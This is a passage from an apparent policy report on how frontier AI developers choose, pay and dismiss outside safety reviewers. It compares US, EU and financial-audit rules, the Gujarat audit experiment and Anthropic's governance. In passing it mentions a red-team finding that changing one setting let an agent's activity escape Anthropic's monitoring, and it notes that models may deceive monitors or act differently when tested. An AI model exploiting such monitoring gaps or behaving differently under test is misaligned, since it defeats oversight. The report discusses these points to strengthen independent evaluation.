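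A developer could make a more binding commitment about reviewers in its framework, which must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The Act penalises a developer that fails to comply with its own framework. If Northgate promised there to keep an evaluator for three years and publish its reasons for any early dismissal, breaking that promise would expose it to a penalty. No developer has to make such a promise, and one that did could still amend its framework, but it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

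#### The report and the penalties

The report goes first to the developer. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and to the attorney general. The developer may make redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify them as far as those concerns permit. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the redactions still apply. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that the drafters expected the state to hold a full copy sometimes.

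The Act does not list the board of directors among the recipients of the audit report, though it requires developers to share anonymous complaints from safety staff with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. Signatories of the White House Accord have promised to send their auditor's report to a board committee, which fills this gap at companies that keep the promise.

A company that fails to obtain an independent audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Bad publicity would probably worry the covered companies more than the fine. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act. It creates no private right of action, so a shareholder who thinks the company hired an auditor unlikely to challenge it can't bring a case under the Act.

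### California regulates the auditors, and New York asks for disclosure

On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws that MLex (2026) treats as groundwork for future audit requirements. One of them, SB 813, sets up a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations", which will assess AI systems and models. According to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, it takes effect on 1 January and requires these organisations to have suitable expertise and credible methods and to remain independent of the companies they assess. His summary describes no limit on tenure or dismissal. The state's Government Operations Agency directs the framework, so a public body will have some say over who counts as a verifier, but developers can choose not to take part.

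From 1 January 2029, the second law, AB 1405, will require anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit in California to register first with the same agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). That definition probably excludes experiments that test whether a model can deceive its monitors, as well as much of the work METR and Apollo Research are doing at OpenAI.

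The law's independence rules go beyond those of Illinois:

- An auditor may not take the job if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. A reasonable fee doesn't count against it.
- It may not audit a system, control or process that it materially designed, built or ran for the client.
- It may not assign someone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
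- Nobody working on the audit may seek or accept a job with the client while the audit lasts.

The first of these could well cover a firm with a large consulting or sales partnership, which the Illinois test might miss. The second covers the firm in Desai's example. The last is unfortunately weaker than in an earlier draft, which barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. Under the final text, an auditor can start negotiating a job with the client within days of signing the report.

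Licensed accountants follow their profession's rules instead of this list. Everyone else must also meet any further professional standards the agency adopts, so California could tighten their requirements without passing a new law.

Under AB 1405, clients still choose their own auditors, but from 2029 they must choose registered ones. To register, an auditor mostly has to submit information and pay a fee, and the state must announce that it doesn't endorse any auditor. The law doesn't limit an auditor's tenure or regulate dismissal by the client. The state can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules, after written notice and a chance to contest the decision. Developers don't control this kind of removal, and it gives auditors a reason not to break the rules to please their clients.

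The report goes to the client, and the law doesn't require the client to publish it or send it to the state, so the public might never know that an audit took place. But the report must describe any material gaps in the auditor's access or evidence, and a board that read it would learn what management had withheld.

New York's RAISE Act requires less. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies as S.8828. Like California's existing law on frontier AI, it requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risk, but it doesn't require them to hire any. Cooley groups both laws with those that generally require developers to assess and disclose their own risks. A developer that used no outside reviewers would have to say so publicly. The Act doesn't specify who should choose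 a reviewer or how long one should serve.

### The FRONTIER Act in Congress

A federal law could replace some of this variety. In late October 2026, Crowell & Moring reported that Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that covers internal risk management, corporate governance and independent third-party evaluation. The firm's report doesn't cover who would choose the evaluator. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

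Illinois lets developers satisfy its law by meeting a designated federal one, but only if the federal law requires independent audits under rules at least roughly as strict. A federal act that vaguely promised evaluation wouldn't qualify, while one that copied the Illinois audit would qualify but extend its gaps on tenure and dismissal to the whole country. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". If she is right, legislators in other states will soon be looking for a text to copy, and the Illinois law is the obvious choice.

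### Europe

#### Experts appointed by the Commission

Unlike the American state laws, the European Union's AI Act lets a regulator appoint outside reviewers. Under Article 92, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, can evaluate a general-purpose AI model, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. These experts report to the Commission, and the developer can't choose or remove them. A developer that refuses them access to the model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $3 million for a repeat violation in Illinois.

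The experts must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, not just the one they are examining. This test is much stricter than any in the American laws. Faculty would have trouble meeting it because its parent company, Accenture, has partnerships with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

However, the AI Office can use Article 92 only to judge compliance when the information it has obtained from a developer isn't enough, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the Union as a whole, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on these models only began on 2 August 2026. A developer could go years without facing an expert appointed by the Commission, though the possibility may make it more careful about how it treats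 the reviewers it picks itself.

#### The Code of Practice

The AI Act does not require developers to use outside reviewers for ordinary testing. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and test them adversarially, and a recital (an introductory passage that guides interpretation) allows internal or independent external testing, as appropriate. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is stricter. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the promises about evaluators, and Meta declined to sign.

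Signatories to the Code agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks. They may skip this if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if they searched early and couldn't find anyone suitable. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that relies on the second exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, which may discourage half-hearted searches.

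The developer chooses the evaluator and has to explain the choice in a report to the AI Office. If it used no outside evaluator, it must justify that instead. It also passes on any available reports from the evaluators, subject to confidentiality. Illinois doesn't require developers to explain their choice to a regulator, but this requirement would be easy to add to almost any law.

The Code also comes closer than any other AI-specific instrument to restricting dismissal. Once a model is on the market, signatories give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to it, publish the criteria for selecting them, and promise not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must follow certain rules, such as those on users' data. Cutting off a critic's account would seem to count as technical retaliation.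 But the promise covers access to models after release, so it gives little protection to an embedded assessor watching a training run.

#### Article 37 of the Digital Services Act

The EU already has fuller rules for auditors of technology companies in the Digital Services Act, a law about online platforms. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. The audit covers how well they meet their duties under the Act, including the duty to assess and reduce the risks their services create.

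The platform selects the auditor, but the law limits whom it can choose. In the 12 months before the audit, the auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the matters being audited, and it must commit to selling none for 12 months afterwards. Its fee may not depend on the result, and it may not audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years. More generally, the auditor may not have a conflict of interest with the platform or any company connected to it.

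If these rules applied to AI developers, a nonprofit reviewer that takes no money would pass easily. Accenture could argue that helping clients install Claude is unrelated to the matters under audit and so falls outside the 12-month rule, but the general ban could still disqualify it. The tenure limit would disqualify nobody for some time, because none of OpenAI's four embedded assessors has existed for ten years.

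Ten years is also a generous limit for people who worry that auditors grow too close to their clients. A platform can still drop a critical auditor after one year, because Article 37 has no rule against dismissal or non-renewal. It does forbid platforms to hamper, unduly influence or undermine an audit. Threatening to dismiss an auditor halfway through an audit could break that rule, but hiring a friendlier one the next year probably wouldn't.

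The rules on the report are better than those in Illinois. An auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". After either of the last two, the platform has a month to explain how it will act on the recommendations or why it won't follow them. Under Article 42, the platform must send the audit report to the Commission and the national regulator, and publish it within three months of receiving it. The platform can remove confidential information from the public version, but the regulators get the full text, so it can't use redactions to hide a bad finding from them.

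### The answers side by side

In the table, "blank" means the instrument has no rule on the point, and "not reported" means public summaries of the law or bill don't describe one.

| Instrument | Does it require outside review? | Who chooses the reviewer? | Test of independence | Limit on tenure | Limit on dismissal | Who receives the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Pledged, but not binding | Blank; the company by default | "Independent", with no definition | Blank | Blank | An independent board committee |
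| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | The developer | No financial interest on either side; no pay tied to results | Blank | Blank | The developer; the state and the public get redacted copies |
| California SB 813 | No, voluntary | Not reported | Independent of the companies assessed | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| California AB 1405 | No; it regulates those who carry out audits | Blank; the client by default, from registered auditors | No relationship likely to impair objectivity; no auditing of one's own work; limits on moving between client and auditor | Blank | Blank for the client; the state can strike auditors off | The client |
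| New York RAISE Act | No; developers disclose their use of third parties | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Includes third-party evaluation; not yet law | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | No; the Commission may order an evaluation | The Commission | Independent of every AI provider | Blank | The developer has no power to dismiss | The Commission |
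| EU Code of Practice | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | The developer, which explains its choice to the AI Office | Independent, external and qualified | Blank | No retaliation for testing or publishing after release; otherwise blank | The developer; available reports also go to the AI Office |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Yes, yearly, for large platforms | The platform | No conflicts of interest; no related services for 12 months before or after; no pay tied to results | Ten consecutive years | Blank, apart from a ban on undue influence | The platform, the Commission and the national regulator; the public gets an edited version |

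## Does a reviewer's independence depend on who hires and pays?

Most of the laws and pledges in that table let the developer choose the reviewer. Research on other kinds of auditors gives some idea of how much that matters.

### The argument from client selection

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, apply an old argument about auditors to AI. The client chooses the reviewer, and the reviewer wants the client to choose it again. An adverse report makes that less likely, so reports lean towards the client. Their precedent is the credit rating business before 2008, when a bank that didn't get a top rating for a package of securities could take it to another agency. (All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have an interest in how this market develops.)

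The first step holds almost everywhere in AI, and developers also decide whether to commission a review at all. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that developers who commission reviews case by case may do so when they expect good results. Even an honest reviewer can't correct for reviews that were never commissioned.

The second step looks weaker for nonprofits that take no fee, though they still depend on developers for access. A group that studies the most advanced models has only a handful of developers to turn to, whereas an accounting firm that loses a client can look for another among thousands.

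The third step is the most doubtful. There is some evidence for it in financial auditing. Chow and Rice (1982), in *Qualified Audit Opinions and Auditor Switching*, found that American companies changed auditors more often after a qualified opinion, in which the auditor accepts the accounts only with reservations. In AI the record is short, and one prominent case points the other way. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and, as Charnock and colleagues report, found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Seven months later Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. But a developer may welcome the discovery of a fault that its engineers can fix, so this case is poor evidence of how a developer would treat a reviewer whose finding delayed a release by six months.

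The last step doesn't require anyone to lie, because a reviewer can give the client the benefit of the doubt on many small questions and believe each answer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

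#### Is a good name worth more than one client?

The usual reply to concerns about who hires and pays a reviewer is that the reviewer needs a good reputation to stay in business. An auditor with many clients would be foolish to risk losing them all to please one, so DeAngelo (1981) argued in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* that large auditors should be more trustworthy.

Whether the reply works depends on the chance of getting caught. Let *V* be the value of future work from the client, and let *p* be the amount by which an adverse report lowers the chance of getting it. Let *R* be what the reviewer would lose if people learned that it had softened a report, and *d* the chance that they do. Softening pays when

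*pV* > *dR*.

Suppose that future work from Northgate, the invented developer, is worth $2 million to Larch, its reviewer, and that an adverse report would cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 60%. Reporting honestly then costs Larch $600,000 on average. Suppose also that being caught softening the report would cost Larch $10 million, five times the value of Northgate's business. If the chance of being caught is only 5%, the expected loss is $500,000, so Larch comes out ahead by softening. At a 20% chance, the expected loss rises to $2 million, and softening costs Larch far more than it saves.

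The calculation also treats Larch as one person. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, earned well under 1% of its worldwide revenue from Enron, so by DeAngelo's reasoning it had a strong motive to be strict. But the partner who ran the Enron account had much more to lose if Enron left. Andersen "looked the other way", as Koivula and Tlaie put it, and the firm collapsed in 2002.

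Duflo and colleagues note that when clients do the hiring, an auditor can gain from a reputation for leniency. They also cite some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more in the market they studied. Both can be true if some clients want a credible report and others want an easy pass.

### The Gujarat experiment

That market, for pollution audits in the industrial state of Gujarat in western India, provided the strongest test of the argument so far. Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and sent a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

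The scheme had formal safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could lose them for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But judging by prices, few people seemed to take the work seriously. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were apparently selling reports without taking all the measurements.

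With the regulator's help, Duflo and colleagues took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and changed the rules for a randomly chosen half of them in 2009 and 2010. The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
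- Staff from engineering colleges went back, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

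Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at plants that had hired their own auditors, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' readings under both sets of rules.

| Measure | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles just under the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
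| Repeat readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of audits over repeats in the share of readings within the limit, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Average understatement of pollution, all pollutants | 0.30 standard deviations | 0.09 standard deviations |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of repeat readings exceeded it. Auditors favoured figures just below the limit, which showed the client complying and were more believable than very low ones. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors with assigned plants still reported too many figures just below the limit.

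Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. These firms reported compliance less often at plants they were assigned to than at plants that had hired them, so better firms joining the scheme can't explain the result. This casts doubt on relying on a reviewer's good character when choosing one.

#### Effects on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions directly. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the gap came from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduced the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

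The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Honest audits led the dirtiest plants to clean up but not the moderately dirty ones, which makes sense because a bad report was much more likely to bring severe penalties for the dirtiest. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10%.

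#### What the experiment can't separate

The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so Duflo and colleagues can't tell how much of the effect came from taking the choice away from the plant and how much from the repeat measurements or the better pay. Accuracy pay may have mattered by itself, because reported pollution at the assigned plants jumped at the start of the second year, when that pay began. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without random assignment, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency even with some checking, while an assigned auditor whose work wasn't checked could pocket the higher fee or take a bribe.

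The experiment supports changing who appoints and pays reviewers as long as somebody also checks their work. It is weaker evidence for changing the appointment alone. It lasted only two years, and the paper warns that the people doing the checks might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's auditors sold cheap certificates that their clients needed to satisfy a legal duty. METR and Apollo Research do research that their staff care about, and being caught in a whitewash could put them out of business, so there is no good reason to assume that they fake results at anything like the Gujarat rate. The finding about firms that worked under both sets of rules is still relevant, because it suggests looking at the terms of a job as well as the reputation of whoever takes it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) similarly treats independence as a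 property of the arrangements for an evaluation, not just of the evaluator.

The repeat measurement is the hardest part to copy. Two engineers who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar numbers, and the law sets a limit to compare them with. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether a model would deceive its developer. The result depends on the prompts, tools, computing power and days available, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. If a second reviewer found a dangerous ability that the first had missed, the first might have been lenient, less skilled or short of time, so a regulator couldn't safely base reviewers' pay on the difference.

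Some AI findings are easier to repeat. At Anthropic, METR found that changing one setting relabelled an agent's activity so that the monitoring software no longer covered it. A second reviewer could make the same change on the same system and see whether the activity still escaped monitoring. Reviewers could also recheck whether a developer ran the tests it claims, or re-score a sample of saved transcripts. A developer would need to preserve the exact version of the model and the software around it, since both may change within weeks.

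Kalkar and colleagues propose checking the reviewer's procedure when its judgements can't be repeated exactly. A reviewer would write its plan in advance, and payment would depend on whether it followed the plan and justified any changes. An oversight body would then re-examine a random sample of reviews, along with the high-stakes ones and any that had drawn credible complaints. These checks would catch a reviewer that skipped half its tests, but would do less about one that ran every test and described worrying results in soothing language.

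A shortage of reviewers would make random assignment difficult. Gujarat had 42 working audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all certified to do the same standard job. OpenAI's four assessors each have a different specialty, so random assignment could send experts on deception to examine a training system they had never seen. Even for financial audits, where a new auditor needs time to learn a client's books, Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than one year may work better.

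Central payment would also do less for the independence of nonprofit reviewers than it did for that of Gujarat's auditors. METR already refuses developers' money but still needs their invitation, which a developer could withhold even if a pooled fund covered METR's costs. Accenture's wider business with Anthropic could be worth more than any evaluation fee, and central payment would leave that incentive in place.

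Somebody also has to act on a truthful report. The Gujarat regulator could cut off a plant's electricity. A reviewer at OpenAI can take its concerns to a board committee and, within limits, to the public. If neither responds, making reviews more honest may change very little about how the company builds its models.

### How financial auditing answers the problem

Companies have hired and paid their own financial auditors for well over a century. Lawmakers have mostly kept that arrangement but moved the hiring decision away from the managers whose figures the auditor checks.

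In the United States, section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after Enron's collapse, makes the board's audit committee directly responsible for appointing, paying, retaining and overseeing the auditor, including settling its disagreements with management. The auditor reports directly to the committee. Committee members must be independent directors who take no consulting or other fees from the company beyond their pay as directors, and the company must give the committee the money it needs to pay the auditor. Rule 10A-3 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) implements these requirements by barring stock exchanges from listing companies that don't comply.

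A listed company must also disclose a change of auditor. Under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, the SEC's form for urgent company news, it has four business days to report whether the auditor resigned, declined to continue or was dismissed, and whether the audit committee approved the change. The company must also disclose any important disagreements with the auditor, and any adverse or qualified opinions, from roughly the past two years. It then has to ask the departing auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with this account, and the letter becomes public. The company doesn't have to give its reason for a dismissal, but if it falsely describes the parting as friendly, it risks being contradicted publicly by the auditor.

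Shareholders have a more direct role in Britain. Under the Companies Act 2006, a public company's shareholders normally appoint the auditor each year by a simple majority. They also set the auditor's fee or decide how to set it, and usually leave that to the directors. The directors may fill a vacancy between meetings, but only the shareholders can remove an auditor before its term ends. This takes a vote at a meeting with special notice, and the auditor can put its case to the shareholders in writing first.

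An auditor that leaves a listed British company must give the company a statement of its reasons. The company must send the statement to its shareholders within 14 days unless it asks a court to block it, for instance because the auditor is using it to publicise something defamatory. The auditor also sends a copy to the public register of companies. An auditor that resigns over a serious problem can require the directors to call a shareholders' meeting to hear its explanation.

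Either country's exit rules would have changed the earlier example, in which Northgate replaces Larch after a critical audit. Under the American rule, Northgate would have had to disclose the disagreement, and Larch could have contradicted Northgate's account. Under the British rule, Larch would have given its own reasons. Neither rule would have saved Larch's job, but the next reviewer would have known what happened and could have asked about it before signing. A law or contract could create a similar duty for safety reviewers without settling the harder question of who should choose them.

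How well the appointment rules protect independence depends largely on who controls the company. An American audit committee is only as independent as the people who elect its members. In Britain, shareholders appoint the auditor by simple majority, so a shareholder with 51% of the votes can choose the auditor alone. Some European countries, however, give minority shareholders a way to replace the auditor.

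### Rotation, other fees and shareholder votes

Regulators have introduced further protections against auditors growing too close to their clients. The evidence on whether these protections work is more mixed than campaigners on either side tend to suggest.

#### Rotation

American law makes the lead partner on an audit step aside after five years but lets the firm stay indefinitely. The European Union generally makes the firm itself leave after ten years, although member states may allow up to 20 if the company puts the job out to tender. Britain allows 20 on that condition. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former SEC chairmen testified for compulsory firm rotation when Congress was writing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but the final law did not include it.

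Congress asked for a study instead, and in 2003 the US General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) reported that nearly all the large audit firms expected compulsory rotation to raise first-year audit costs by more than 20%, because a new auditor has to learn the business. Those firms weren't neutral, since they stood to lose long-standing clients. But some independent evidence also favours long relationships. Carcello and Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, found that fraud was more likely in an auditor's first three years with a client than in later ones, and found no rise in fraud at companies with very long-serving auditors.

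Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) reached a more favourable view of rotation in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, using Chinese data. Auditors demanded more corrections to the accounts in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation, and again in the new partner's first. Perhaps the outgoing partner was more careful because a colleague would soon see the work, and the new partner then looked at the accounts afresh. This is compatible with the less favourable finding, because the Chinese rule required a new partner but let the firm stay, with its files and knowledge of the client.

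Rotating auditors was not enough in Gujarat. The state's three-year limit on audit firms was already in force when auditors were misreporting nearly a third of readings as compliant. A plant that has to change its auditor every three years can still choose a lenient one each time.

For AI, Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators between reviews if there are enough of them. If there aren't, they suggest that the evaluators' colleagues who work outside the developer check the findings periodically. This resembles the Chinese arrangement, and a reviewer could adopt it without the developer's permission. They also prefer requiring evaluators to disclose past connections to a blanket ban, because few people have the right skills and many of them have worked for a developer.

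#### Fees for other services

In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Koivula and Tlaie treat the case as a lesson in financial dependence and write that research on financial auditing shows a systematic bias towards management, but the research on these fees is more divided.

Two studies from 2002 differ on whether fees for other services compromise an auditor's independence. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, found that companies that paid their auditors relatively more for such services showed more signs of manipulating their reported profits. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied companies in financial trouble and found that these fees did not significantly affect whether the auditor warned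 that the company might fail. An auditor may well give in on a debatable accounting estimate but still warn of a looming bankruptcy, because staying silent would certainly lead to lawsuits.

Lawmakers have set limits despite the lack of agreement. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bans auditors from selling certain services to their audit clients, including bookkeeping and the design of financial systems, and requires the audit committee to approve any others in advance. The European Union also caps fees for permitted extra services at 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years. A similar cap would let a safety reviewer sell its client a small amount of advice but would rule out a large sales partnership.

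#### Votes on the auditor

American law doesn't require a shareholder vote on the auditor. Most large companies hold one anyway to ratify the audit committee's choice, and support usually exceeds 95%. Brokers may vote shares on this question when the owners have sent no instructions, which raises the figure. A high vote could mean either satisfaction or indifference.

In a rare shareholder revolt in 2018, about 35% of the votes at General Electric went against KPMG, its auditor since 1909. KPMG stayed on, and two years later the company announced that Deloitte would take over for 2021. Investors may have contributed to the change, but General Electric also had accounting troubles that would have given any board a reason to consider a new auditor.

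*Shareholder Voting on Auditor Selection, Audit Fees, and Audit Quality* (Dao, Raghunandan and Rama, 2012) found that companies that let shareholders vote on the choice of auditor paid higher audit fees and were less likely to need to correct their accounts later. This may be because directors buy a more thorough audit when they have to defend their choice in public, but the finding fits equally well with careful companies being more likely to volunteer for a vote.

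### The evaluators' own standards

AI reviewers have started to write rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for outside evaluators, publishes AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for an evaluation. Transluce will use it in its final report to document its working conditions at OpenAI. Used this way, the standard works a little like the notice on Form 8-K. It can't force OpenAI to grant anything, but readers can compare the terms with a fixed list, which makes a missing term harder to pass over.

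The Forum has set out separate minimum conditions for embedded assessments. Drawing on them, Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to meet the September open letter's conditions on commercial ties and pay, keep full editorial control, and disclose and manage conflicts of interest. They separately accept giving the developer a narrow right to redact sensitive information.

Transluce's pilot does well on financial independence because it is unpaid, but its editorial independence is less clear-cut. Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI may ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, which could cover much of what an embedded team learns. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This ban goes further than the narrow redactions that Charnock and colleagues have in mind, and it covers the models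 that outsiders have the least chance of testing themselves.

Transluce's independence policy can govern what Transluce does, including whose money it accepts, but a developer can still choose not to invite it back. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes outside assessments as a way to add "methodological independence". A reviewer can also largely supply that itself if the developer gives it enough access and time.

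Reviewers can count on renewed access only if the developer commits to it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* proposes that joint testing and access programmes have written, multi-year agreements covering the terms, duration and renewal of access. It also asks whether participants can publish, replicate and continue an evaluation. Transluce, for example, would need OpenAI's permission to repeat its tests on the unreleased models.

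## Who controls the boards that oversee the reviewers?

Having a board committee choose the reviewer instead of managers protects the reviewer only if the managers can't replace the committee. At Anthropic, a trust and the founders share control of the board, and at OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints every director. Founders have enough votes to choose the directors at Meta, at Google's parent company Alphabet, and at SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI.

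### Anthropic

Anthropic calls its structure new and without direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It has five classes of shares, according to Financial Express's account of the amended prospectus.

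| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes most of the board; generally no other vote | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
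| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote covers most proposals put to shareholders and the election of directors to seats that the trust doesn't fill. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Google and Amazon receive Class N shares. Those shares give them no say in choosing directors, though an investor of that size can obtain other influence by contract. Class N shares generally become Class A when their owner sells them to an unrelated buyer.

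#### Founder LLC

The seven co-founders hold the Class F share through Founder LLC. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the share, and the majority decides. Four people can therefore direct 50.1% of the general vote, and that percentage stays the same however many new shares Anthropic issues.

The founders own much less of the company than they control. Before the listing, The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%. The other six each have almost as many Class A shares as he does, so the group probably owns around 14%. Those shares carry votes too, so if the founders held 14% of Class A, they would have about 57% of the general vote in total.

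No single founder has that power. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* points out that Amodei has one of seven votes and his colleagues can outvote him, whereas SpaceX's listing concentrated power in Elon Musk. A founder can lose their place in Founder LLC by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed by Anthropic for cause.

Founder LLC's votes decide three of the board's seven seats. Dario Amodei holds one, and his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the board's chair, holds another. Anthropic hadn't named the third director when details of the prospectus emerged in late September. Outside investors used to have their own seat. In 2023, Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* announced a new director elected by investors in that year's funding round and later ones. The listed company has no such seat, so public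 investors vote on the same three seats as Founder LLC and can't outvote it.

#### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the trust in 2023 to give people with no financial stake in the company power over its board. The trust could at first elect a few directors and was to elect a majority within four years.

The trust now controls three or four of the seven board seats, depending on whether one counts the seventh director. The Straits Times and NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) count four. A more detailed Associated Press report, Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, explains that the trust fills only three seats by itself. It nominates the seventh director but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

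The seventh seat matters most when the trust and the founders disagree. Suppose Anthropic's management ends an evaluator's access after a damaging report, and the three directors elected by the trust alone want to restore it. Management's decision stands unless four of the seven directors vote to overrule it. If the founders' three directors support management, the seventh director decides. The trust can't remove that director for siding with management unless the committee consents. If the seat is empty, the board ties three to three and the decision stands.

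Real directors may be less predictable, since all seven owe duties to the company and none has to follow instructions from whoever elected them. But the example shows why "a majority of the board" overstates what the trust can do without the founders' cooperation. NDTV Profit notes that the trust also can't dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, since its power extends only to directors. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the trust can't make the directors' everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of them if it disagrees with them.

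#### Who chooses the trustees?

The existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, according to the company's announcement of the newest trustee, Ben Bernanke. Trustees own no part of Anthropic and are paid only for their time and service. There are meant to be five trustees, and Anthropic named four in the announcement: Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court.

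Trustees served one-year terms under the original design, but in practice they could stay longer. CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* reports that two founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, left only when Cuéllar joined in early 2026.

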